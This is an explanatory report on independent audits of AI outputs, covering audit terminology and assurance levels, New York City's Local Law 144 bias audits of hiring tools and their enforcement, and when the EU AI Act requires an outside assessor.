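# Independent auditing of AI outputs: what the law requires, how it is done and what is missing

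## What is an independent audit of AI outputs?

An independent audit of AI outputs is a check of what an AI system produces, by someone who neither built nor uses the system. Suppose a software company sells an employer a tool that scores each job application from 0 to 100, and recruiters phone the applicants with the highest scores.

Four parties could check this tool, and each would see a different part of it. The maker has the model and its training data, and can run as many test applications as it likes, but it doesn't know how this employer's applicants differ from its test cases. The employer has the real applicants, their scores and, a year later, some idea of how the people it hired performed. It doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed, which makes it hard to tell whether the scores were right. An outside auditor has only what the maker and employer provide, which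 might be a spreadsheet of past scores or a login for submitting invented applications that differ only in date of birth. A regulator may be able to demand records that an auditor has to request, and could run the same tests if it has staff who know how. The rejected applicant gets one letter, and can't tell from it whether the tool marks down everyone over fifty.

The score is the tool's output. Other systems produce texts, rankings, classifications, recommendations, or actions such as sending a payment. *Article 3*, the page of the European Commission's online guide that gives the definitions in the EU's AI Act, lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs. The Act calls the maker of a system the "provider" and an organisation that uses it the "deployer".

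### Evaluation, validation, certification and audit

People who work on AI use these words loosely. Evaluation is the broadest. NIST, the US government's standards agency, uses it in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) to mean any documented way of determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Testing is a method of evaluation that measures something by a strict, repeatable procedure. Running 5,000 old applications through the hiring tool is a test, while interviewing the recruiters about it is evaluation but not a test.

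Verification and validation are evaluations with particular aims. Verifying the hiring tool means confirming that it meets its specification, for example that it ignores the applicant's name. Validating it means gathering evidence that its scores are good enough for a stated use, such as picking warehouse supervisors at this firm. According to NIST, validation requires knowledge of the user and the use, but verification doesn't. So a maker can't fully validate a tool for an employer it doesn't know. Developers also use the term "validation data" for something different, the data used to tune a model during its development. These definitions aren't settled. In August 2026, NIST asked the public how it should define all four terms, alongside *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), its draft method for designing such assessments.

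The term "conformity assessment" comes from EU product law, where it means the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale. Sometimes the maker carries it out alone. Otherwise, it involves a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated for the purpose. Certification is always a third party's formal statement that something meets set requirements. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, takes this definition from the international standards.

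An audit is narrower than an evaluation. ISO, the international standards organisation, defines it in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it satisfies stated criteria. Much of what is called auditing in AI would not meet this definition. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits of how AI systems fit together with other components and their surroundings. Almost two thirds proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. The review also cites earlier research which found that work described as an AI audit often lacked independent oversight.

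### The parts of an audit

Every audit has an auditee, the organisation under examination, and criteria, the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. Suppose the criterion for the hiring tool is that it must put women through to interview at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The auditor asks the employer, here the auditee, for a year of records as evidence. In those records, the tool put through 600 of 2,000 male applicants (30%) and 315 of 1,500 female applicants (21%). The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the tool does not meet the criterion. ISO calls this result a finding. The conclusion is the overall result of the audit, which the auditor reaches after considering all the findings and the audit's purpose.

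How demanding an audit is depends largely on who wrote the criteria. The auditor must have them before starting. They can come from a statute or a technical standard, but ISO also allows an organisation's own policies, so a company with undemanding policies can get an undemanding audit. A tool can also meet a criterion without doing its job. One that gave applicants random numbers would usually pass the 80% test on a large sample but would be useless for hiring.

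The last part is the level of assurance, which is how much confidence the auditor's conclusion should give. The usual scale comes from accountancy and has two levels. *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), a standard from the international auditing standards board (IAASB), defines both by the risk that the auditor will reach the wrong conclusion when the information is seriously misstated. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the employer's figures are correct in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively, such as "nothing has come to our attention that makes us think the figures are materially wrong." Readers can easily mistake the second statement for the first,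 and an auditor could write it in good faith after checking very little. IAASB therefore requires even limited assurance to raise the reader's confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for companies that build the most capable AI.

IAASB also distinguishes between attestation and direct engagements, either of which can result in a report giving "reasonable assurance". In an attestation engagement, somebody else, usually the company, does the measuring and the practitioner checks the result. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. In an AI audit, confirming an employer's arithmetic would be attestation, while submitting test applications and recording the scores would be a direct engagement.

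Conclusions about an AI system hold only for a limited time, whatever the level of assurance. NIST warns that many findings will be probabilistic and that results expire because systems and their surroundings change. Brundage and colleagues say that results may last only days or weeks in some cases, and they want audit reports to state the conditions that would invalidate their conclusions.

### Who counts as independent

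Standards bodies classify checks by who does them. ISO/IEC's vocabulary *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a first-party check as one done by the organisation that provides the thing being assessed, such as the software company testing its own hiring tool. A second party has an interest in the thing as a user, like an employer trying out the tool before buying it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

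A third-party audit of AI needs an auditor who is independent of both its maker and its user. Under ISO/IEC's rule, an outside consultant who audits the software company on its behalf and under its control is still making a first-party check. The employer is sometimes the second party, but when the question is how it uses the tool, it is the auditee and its own review is a first-party one.

Regulators don't fit clearly into either the second-party or the third-party category. ISO/IEC gives them as an example of organisations that represent users, which makes them second parties, but ISO lists statutory and regulatory audits as third-party audits. It is simpler to treat regulators as a separate category.

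### Testing outputs and checking compliance

In an output audit, the auditor tests what the system produces. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company did what a law or its own published plan says, and may not look at any outputs. Both fit the definition of an audit, and after passing either one, a company can truthfully say in a press release that it "passed an independent audit".

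An employer can keep every promise in its policy and pass a compliance audit even though its hiring tool produces poor outputs. For example, the policy might promise a yearly fairness test, a manager who reviews the results, and a notice to applicants. The auditor finds the test report, the manager's signature and the notice, and passes the employer. But the test covered only applicants for office jobs. Since the spring the employer has also used the tool to hire warehouse staff, and it gives a low score to any warehouse applicant with a gap in their employment, which affects many people who have been ill or raising children.

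A second employer has the opposite problem. Its tool predicts job performance well and selects men and women at almost the same rate, so an auditor who tests the outputs finds nothing wrong. But the employer has skipped its yearly review, lost its records and told applicants nothing. It fails a compliance audit, and should, because without records nobody there would notice if the tool later went wrong.

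Auditing outputs and checking legal compliance can overlap. If a law limits the outputs themselves, for example by setting a maximum error rate, an auditor has to test outputs to check compliance. An auditor can also take a middle course and rerun a sample of the company's own tests to see whether the company carried them out as described. Brundage and colleagues include this in their second assurance level. The important distinction is whether the auditor examined any outputs or only paperwork about them.

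It would be wrong to conclude that output audits are the real thing and compliance audits a poor substitute. An auditor can be right about the outputs of one system and still leave people with a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways to commit one:

- The auditor tests the well-behaved public product, while the company runs a riskier version internally or has built one for a particular customer.
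- After the audit, the company changes a filter, an instruction or the set of tools the model can use. The model is the same and its behaviour is not.
- The model refuses dangerous requests in a chat window, but does harm as part of a larger system that carries out long chains of actions.
- The public service is secure, but a thief could copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from a poorly guarded server and run it with no safeguards at all.

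Testing outputs cannot reveal how well a company guards its servers, so an auditor has to examine that directly. Current practice favours narrower tests, and Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI were aimed at the model alone and 3% at the full system. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, similarly objects that outsiders have mostly tested the most capable models through external interfaces before release, though the risks also depend on how developers use and govern those models internally.

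### Why bring in an outsider?

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest recent argument for having outsiders check AI systems, focusing on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The people who bear the risks of these systems can't see how companies build and test them. Publishing everything would not solve this, because some details would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, and most readers couldn't interpret the rest. That leaves companies "grading their own homework", as Brundage and colleagues put it. A company knows its own system best, but when it is racing to release a product, it has reasons to go easy on itself, and its safety staff can come under pressure to test less or approve early. The remaining option is for an independent expert to examine the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors have long done.

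For the hiring tool, the secrets are mostly applicants' personal data and the vendor's model, and the stakes are lower. But applicants are in the same position as the public is with frontier AI, because each sees only one decision and discrimination shows up only across thousands of decisions.

There is some evidence that outside checks find problems. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested frontier models before release and identified safety problems, which the developers then fixed. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting manufacturers certify themselves. However, they also list Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals although they had outside auditors. So the record supports independent checks by people with the access and the incentive to find fault, which requires much more than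 an outsider's signature. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR, and would presumably get more work if the proposal succeeded.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, supports independent audits of AI. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed audit system could miss the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public.

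### Four kinds of legal duty

Laws on checking AI differ in who does the checking and what the checkers examine. Almost all the duties these laws impose are one of four kinds, or a mixture of them.

| Kind of duty | What it would mean for the hiring tool | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider tests outputs | An independent auditor analyses the scores, or submits applications and records what comes back | Anything the criteria don't cover, and any version the auditor didn't test |
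| An outsider checks compliance | An independent auditor confirms that the employer ran its yearly test and notified applicants | Whether the scores are any good |
| The regulator tests | A public agency obtains the tool or its records and runs its own analysis | Every tool the agency has no time or staff to examine |
| The company tests itself | The maker or employer runs the test and keeps the results, or files them | Whether anyone without a stake in the answer would agree |

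The fourth kind is the most common, but laws often combine kinds. For example, a legislature may require companies to test themselves and then have an outsider confirm that they did, even though no independent person has run the test. Even a duty of the first kind may achieve little if the law defines its target narrowly. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, imposes such a duty by requiring audits of automated hiring tools, but CDT judges that its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

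## What does New York City's hiring law require, and what has it shown?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools to have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) calls for an output audit, in which the auditor calculates how the tool's scores or selections differ between groups of applicants. But the auditor can work entirely from records that the employer or vendor supplies, without ever running the tool.

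### Which tools count

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification, ranking or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, narrowed this definition in its rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

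The law applies to the tool that scores applications from 0 to 100 if the employer's formula gives the score 50% of the weight, the recruiter's rating 30% and experience 20%. It doesn't apply if the score and the rating count for 40% each, although the software is the same and still strongly affects who gets an interview. Many employers have no formula, only recruiters who look at the score along with everything else. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool.

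The law covers screening at any stage as well as the final decision, but only for people who have applied for a specific position. An employer can therefore use an unaudited tool to search a bank of CVs and choose whom to invite to apply. The job must also be linked to the city, for example through an office there where the employee works at least part of the time. The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendors that build most of the tools.

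### What the employer must do

The employer may not use the tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor must be able to exercise "objective and impartial judgment". The rules exclude anyone who has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, anyone who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, and anyone with a significant financial interest in either. DCWP doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. The employer or the vendor can choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the client.

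Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on the employment section of its website. The summary must include the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group and the number of people whose group is unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all of this posted for six months after it last uses the tool, but it doesn't have to send anything to the city.

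Employers must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days before using a tool, that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process or an accommodation, but the law doesn't require the employer to offer a different process.

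The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but note that it is unclear under the law whether violations are also counted per system, applicant or job posting.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits. An employer could publish an audit showing that its tool rejects nearly every Black applicant and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. According to DCWP's guidance, the law requires no particular action after a bad result. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, but DCWP doesn't enforce them and refers discrimination complaints to the City Commission on Human Rights.

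### How the numbers work

For a tool that picks applicants, the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who advance. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the *scoring rate*, the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. The *impact ratio* is a group's rate divided by the highest group rate. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

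People usually compare the impact ratio with 0.8, a threshold from the four-fifths rule in US federal hiring guidelines. Under that rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it. One sample audit in the city's rules, for a tool that scores "culture fit", gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. It covers only 12 Asian women, so chance could explain much of the gap, but the rules don't set a standard for statistical significance either.

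Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Auditing the Audits*. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule. Now suppose another 20 women applied without stating their sex, and the tool rejected all of them.

| | Men | Women who stated their sex | All women |
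|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Advanced | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The true ratio is 0.67, but the audit reports 0.80. The only hint of a problem is a note that the tool assessed 20 people of unknown sex. A reader can't tell whether those people were women or whether the tool advanced them. If the tool had advanced all 20, the women's rate would have been 60 out of 120 and the true ratio 1.00. The auditor can't guess applicants' sex from their first names, because the city bans inferred demographic data from these audits.

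### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. DCWP has no public collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers or auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team saved a copy.

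The researchers collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit in the collection. An industry report found that over 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, though such software often falls outside the law. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

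In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Auditors also appeared to have trouble with the basic arithmetic. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate of any group, as the rules require. Auditors differed over which groups to consider when finding the highest rate.

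Missing demographic data makes even the correctly calculated ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several the unknowns far outnumbered everyone else. To test how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues took each group in turn and assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to it and had been unsuccessful. On that assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is deliberately extreme, since the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure dropped to 28%. The true number of low ratios therefore can't be determined from the published audits.

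Pooling data can also hide disparities at individual employers. The rules allow an auditor to combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the resulting audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose the tool advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at one employer, and 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women at another. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the pooled ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity.

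Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. They thought the audits of the vendor HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington likely contained results from the same analyses. This would be lawful if the audits pooled data from several employers, but the researchers could not establish whether they did. Either way, an applicant to one of these companies may learn little from its audit about how that company hires.

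An employer without enough records can use test data, meaning data that does not come from real use of the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data. The city requires only an explanation of where the test data came from, and some of it was useless. One audit used fictitious applicants with scores from a random number generator, so it revealed nothing about the real tool. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

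Even an audit with complete, real data from one employer can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. The scoring rate is the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs, which can be much higher. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, it interviews 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

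Companies nonetheless presented the audits as proof that their tools were fair. One audit based only on test data came with a traffic-light dashboard that showed every result as green. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, but didn't publish the number of applicants in each group. One auditor issued formal passes to tools even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

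### Why so few employers posted audits

Wright and colleagues ran the first large check on compliance soon after the law came into force. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). According to Gerchick and colleagues, the 18 employers had 13 different reports between them.

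These numbers are old, and they don't show that the other 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use an automated tool, or might have decided that its tool carries too little weight in hiring decisions to be covered. It might never have heard of the law. It might have commissioned an audit, disliked the results and kept them private, or it might have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where nobody outside the company can tell whether it is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

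The law also gives employers a reason not to publish audits. A published audit with low impact ratios could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case, which could cost the employer much more than the city's fines. This may partly explain the good results in the 2024 study, where about 96% of the impact ratios in the published reports were above 0.8. An employer with worse figures could have decided that its tool was out of scope, or stopped using it. The 96% figure is consistent with the finding that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio. The 13 reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so a report can have one or two low ratios while nearly all of the others are above 0.8.

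### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary for clients by the law firm DLA Piper.

DCWP had relied mainly on complaints but received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's line for complaints and information, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. DCI also carried out the HireVue audits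 with the matching results.

DCWP made one check of its own, on 32 companies, and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. One company could account for several of these, and it would take an investigation to confirm them, but the difference is still large. DCWP didn't use its enforcement workbook, and it didn't ask the city's technology office for help, although the two had an arrangement for this.

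DCWP took the names of the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the ACLU that identified employers with published audits. Both reviews therefore covered only employers that had made some attempt to comply. Neither included an employer that used a tool and published nothing, which is the most serious way to break this law.

Before the audit came out, Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She said the agency had consulted auditors, businesses and civil-rights groups on the rules, had received few complaints and would continue to put education first. In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one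 in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer reviews of bias audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

This reply isn't very convincing, because a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test complaints never reach the agency. Applicants would also find it hard to complain, because they would need to know that the employer had used a tool, that its output outweighed every other factor and that no valid audit existed.

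The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly headed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over in early 2026. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) reported a budget of about $78.5 million and permission to employ 561 people, the most in the agency's history, though it had only 409 staff at the time. He listed recent cases involving delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a used-car dealer, among others, but none under Local Law 144.

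That could change. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among his priorities and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The council has meanwhile ordered more research through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Public reports of fines under Local Law 144 in 2026 are hard to find, though the agency may have settled cases without announcing them.

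### Did the design, the scope or the enforcement fail?

All three did, but the evidence for each is different. Weak enforcement is well documented and is the easiest of the three to fix. Better enforcement would get more audits posted and catch auditors who were not independent. It would do little about the most misleading audits, because many of their faults are lawful. An inspector who followed the rules would have to accept an audit that pools employers' data and so hides the results at each one, or a scoring rate unrelated to the employer's cut-off.

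These are design faults, and they appear even among employers that complied with the law. The lack of a pass mark is more debatable. The law was meant to work through publicity. Applicants would avoid employers whose tools looked biased, so employers would choose fairer tools. That could work without a pass mark if applicants could find the audits and trust the numbers. But researchers needed hundreds of hours to find 44 reports. Most people also can't afford to turn down a job because of an impact ratio, and employers don't have to offer them another way to apply.

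The narrow scope is probably the main reason so few audits exist, as CDT's criticism of the law also suggests. This is hard to prove because nobody has examined a sample of the employers that have posted nothing to see what tools they use and how much weight they give the scores. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave DCWP no power to start such investigations. The Comptroller disagreed and found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. If the Comptroller is right, DCWP could find out how many employers are out of scope by questioning a few dozen that have posted nothing, starting with large companies. In its reply, DCWP declined to do something similar.

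Wright and colleagues, who criticize the law, also credit it with creating a market for algorithm auditors and making public some information about hiring tools that nobody outside the companies had before. It has also given regulators a chance to see which auditing methods work. Without the duty to publish, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't have discovered the random scores or the missing applicants. Based on what went wrong in New York, they recommend that future laws have employers file every audit with the regulator, have the regulator publish them all in one place, keep old versions available, and have auditors examine discrimination on more grounds than race and sex.

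Other states have so far regulated AI in hiring without requiring bias audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes two examples. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI for purposes such as hiring. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's but relies on notices rather than bias audits. It does let courts deciding a discrimination claim consider whether the employer tested its tool for bias, so an employer there may still choose to pay for an audit.

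## When does European Union law require an outside assessor?

The maker of the hiring tool could sell it throughout the European Union without any outsider checking it. The EU's AI Act classes such tools as high-risk but leaves their assessment to the maker. The Act requires an outside assessor only for some biometric systems and for certain products, such as medical devices, and most of those products already needed one. None of these duties starts before December 2027. For the most capable general-purpose models, outside evaluation depends on a voluntary code and on whether the European Commission chooses to use its testing powers. A different law, the Digital Services Act, already requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to that group.

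### Who assesses high-risk systems

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, a lift or a toy, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk because it is used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

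The makers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for which the Act gives no figure. Before selling the system, they must show through a conformity assessment that they have met these requirements.

Article 43 sets out who carries out the assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its online guide to the Act, makers of systems in every Annex III area except biometrics must use internal control, a procedure that involves no notified body. The maker checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the product as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity. This procedure applies to software that marks exams, rates borrowers or helps police judge the reliability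 of evidence.

Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for more work.

For biometric systems, the assessment route depends on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A maker that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. If it has applied the standards in full, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if it has applied only part of the standard, or if no standard exists and the Commission has issued no substitute rules (called common specifications). If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the maker must use a notified body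 for the restricted part.

| System | Who assesses it | Duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition for a stadium, standards applied in full | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition for a stadium, standards missing or applied in part | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition for the police, standards missing or applied in part | A public authority acting as the notified body | 2 December 2027 |
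| AI in a medical device that already needs a notified body | A notified body, as part of the device's existing assessment | 2 August 2028 |

### A hiring tool

In New York, an employer can avoid the audit duty by giving the tool's score too little weight to trigger it. That would be harder in the EU. The AI Act exempts some Annex III systems that don't materially influence decisions, but never those that profile people, and scoring applicants on their personal data is almost certainly profiling. The tool would therefore be high-risk however recruiters used it.

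Because the tool is high-risk, its maker must produce more documentation than New York requires, but no independent auditor is needed. The maker must look for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to prevent them and document the results. Suppose it finds that women advance at 70% of the rate for men. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so the maker decides whether the difference is acceptable and records its reasons. A regulator can ask for the file later, but applicants have no published table of impact ratios to read.

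The EU has tried to solve the problem of missing demographic data, which made many New York audits unreliable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It allows makers and users of AI to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But one condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. On a literal reading, a company could calculate selection rates by ethnicity but couldn't give the records to an independent auditor to check the calculation. The auditor could review only the method and the totals.

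Existing tools may also be exempt from the new rules for years. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market before the rules start needs no conformity assessment until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a maker that sells one copy in October 2027 can sell identical copies to new customers in 2029 without assessing them. When the intended users are public authorities, the maker must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. Vendors often update machine-learning products, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

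An outsider could still become involved after the sale. If the developer of a general-purpose model also sold a hiring tool based on it, the Commission's AI Office would be the tool's only supervisor under the Act. The AI Office can inspect the company's premises, order access to the system and appoint independent experts and auditors to help it, but it has no duty to do any of this for a particular tool.

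### A remote face-recognition system

Now suppose a company sells cameras and software that compare the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of banned fans. Assume data-protection law allows the stadium to do this. The Act calls this comparison remote biometric identification and lists it in Annex III along with biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Software that only confirms someone's identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, is not in this group.

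If the standards aren't ready, or a company has followed only some of them, the company must apply to a notified body. It can choose any that is designated for biometric systems. Once the standards are complete and the company follows them, it can assess itself. Outside assessment of biometric systems is therefore largely a substitute for missing standards.

When the outside procedure applies to a system for a police force, an immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, a regulator called the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, instead of a firm chosen by the maker. For police systems, this regulator is normally the data-protection authority. The Act separately bans most police use of live face recognition in public places, and having a certificate does not exempt a system from that ban.

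The choice of assessor also changes if the maker built the system on its own general-purpose model and the AI Office supervises that system. The Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment the law requires before such a system is sold. The Commission gives the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly. The maker doesn't choose the notified body but still pays it directly.

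### What a notified body may examine

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the outside assessor, called a notified body, first examines the maker's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, developing and testing AI. It also examines the technical documentation of the particular system, including the maker's test reports. The assessment can end with an examination of the model itself.

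The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for its task. This access can be remote. In the stadium example, the notified body might find that the company had tested its software on passport-style photographs, while the stadium's cameras film moving crowds from above. It could then require the company to provide more evidence or run further tests. If the company's tests still don't satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

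The assessor may examine the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways to verify conformity, found them insufficient and made a reasoned request. This access is subject to the laws that protect trade secrets and intellectual property.

So the procedure begins as a compliance audit and becomes an output audit only if the assessor isn't satisfied. This saves work when the maker's tests are good, but the notified body has to decide whether to run its own tests by reading mostly what the maker wrote. A cautious assessor could do far more testing than a trusting one under the same rules.

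The notified body also has to decide what counts as adequate performance. Suppose 40,000 people enter the stadium, the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000, and it identifies nine of the ten banned fans who turn up. It will produce about 49 alerts, and about 40 of them will be for the wrong person, even though the company can truthfully advertise a false-match rate of 0.1%. Whether this performance is "appropriate" depends on what stewards do after an alert, which the assessor can't learn from the software alone.

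If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which for an Annex III system can last up to four years. If the system fails, the body must explain its refusal in detail. If the refusal is due to the training data, the maker must retrain the system before applying again. Annex VII requires the notified body to give the maker its reasoned decision, but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

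Changes to a system can lead to reassessment before its certificate expires. The maker must report any change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose, and the notified body decides whether to reassess. Systems that keep learning after sale are a partial exception, because changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The notified body also periodically audits the maker's quality management system and may run new tests during those audits. It may also visit the sites where the maker develops and tests its AI.

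### Products that already have an outside assessor

Under EU medical-device law, software that marks suspected tumours on a scan generally already needs a notified body's approval. The AI Act adds its own requirements on data, oversight and accuracy to that assessment, so the maker doesn't need a second assessor. The Act also gives the notified body the right to examine datasets, run tests and, as a last resort, see the model.

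The Omnibus also added the maker's quality management system for AI and the periodic audits to this combined assessment. But it narrowed the Act's effect on products in other ways. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control is no longer a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger someone. A product that needs outside approval only for a reason such as radio interference doesn't become high-risk for that reason.

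Adding AI to a product doesn't by itself make a notified body compulsory. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. They can still do so for a high-risk AI system, but only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. If these don't exist, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor, as with face recognition.

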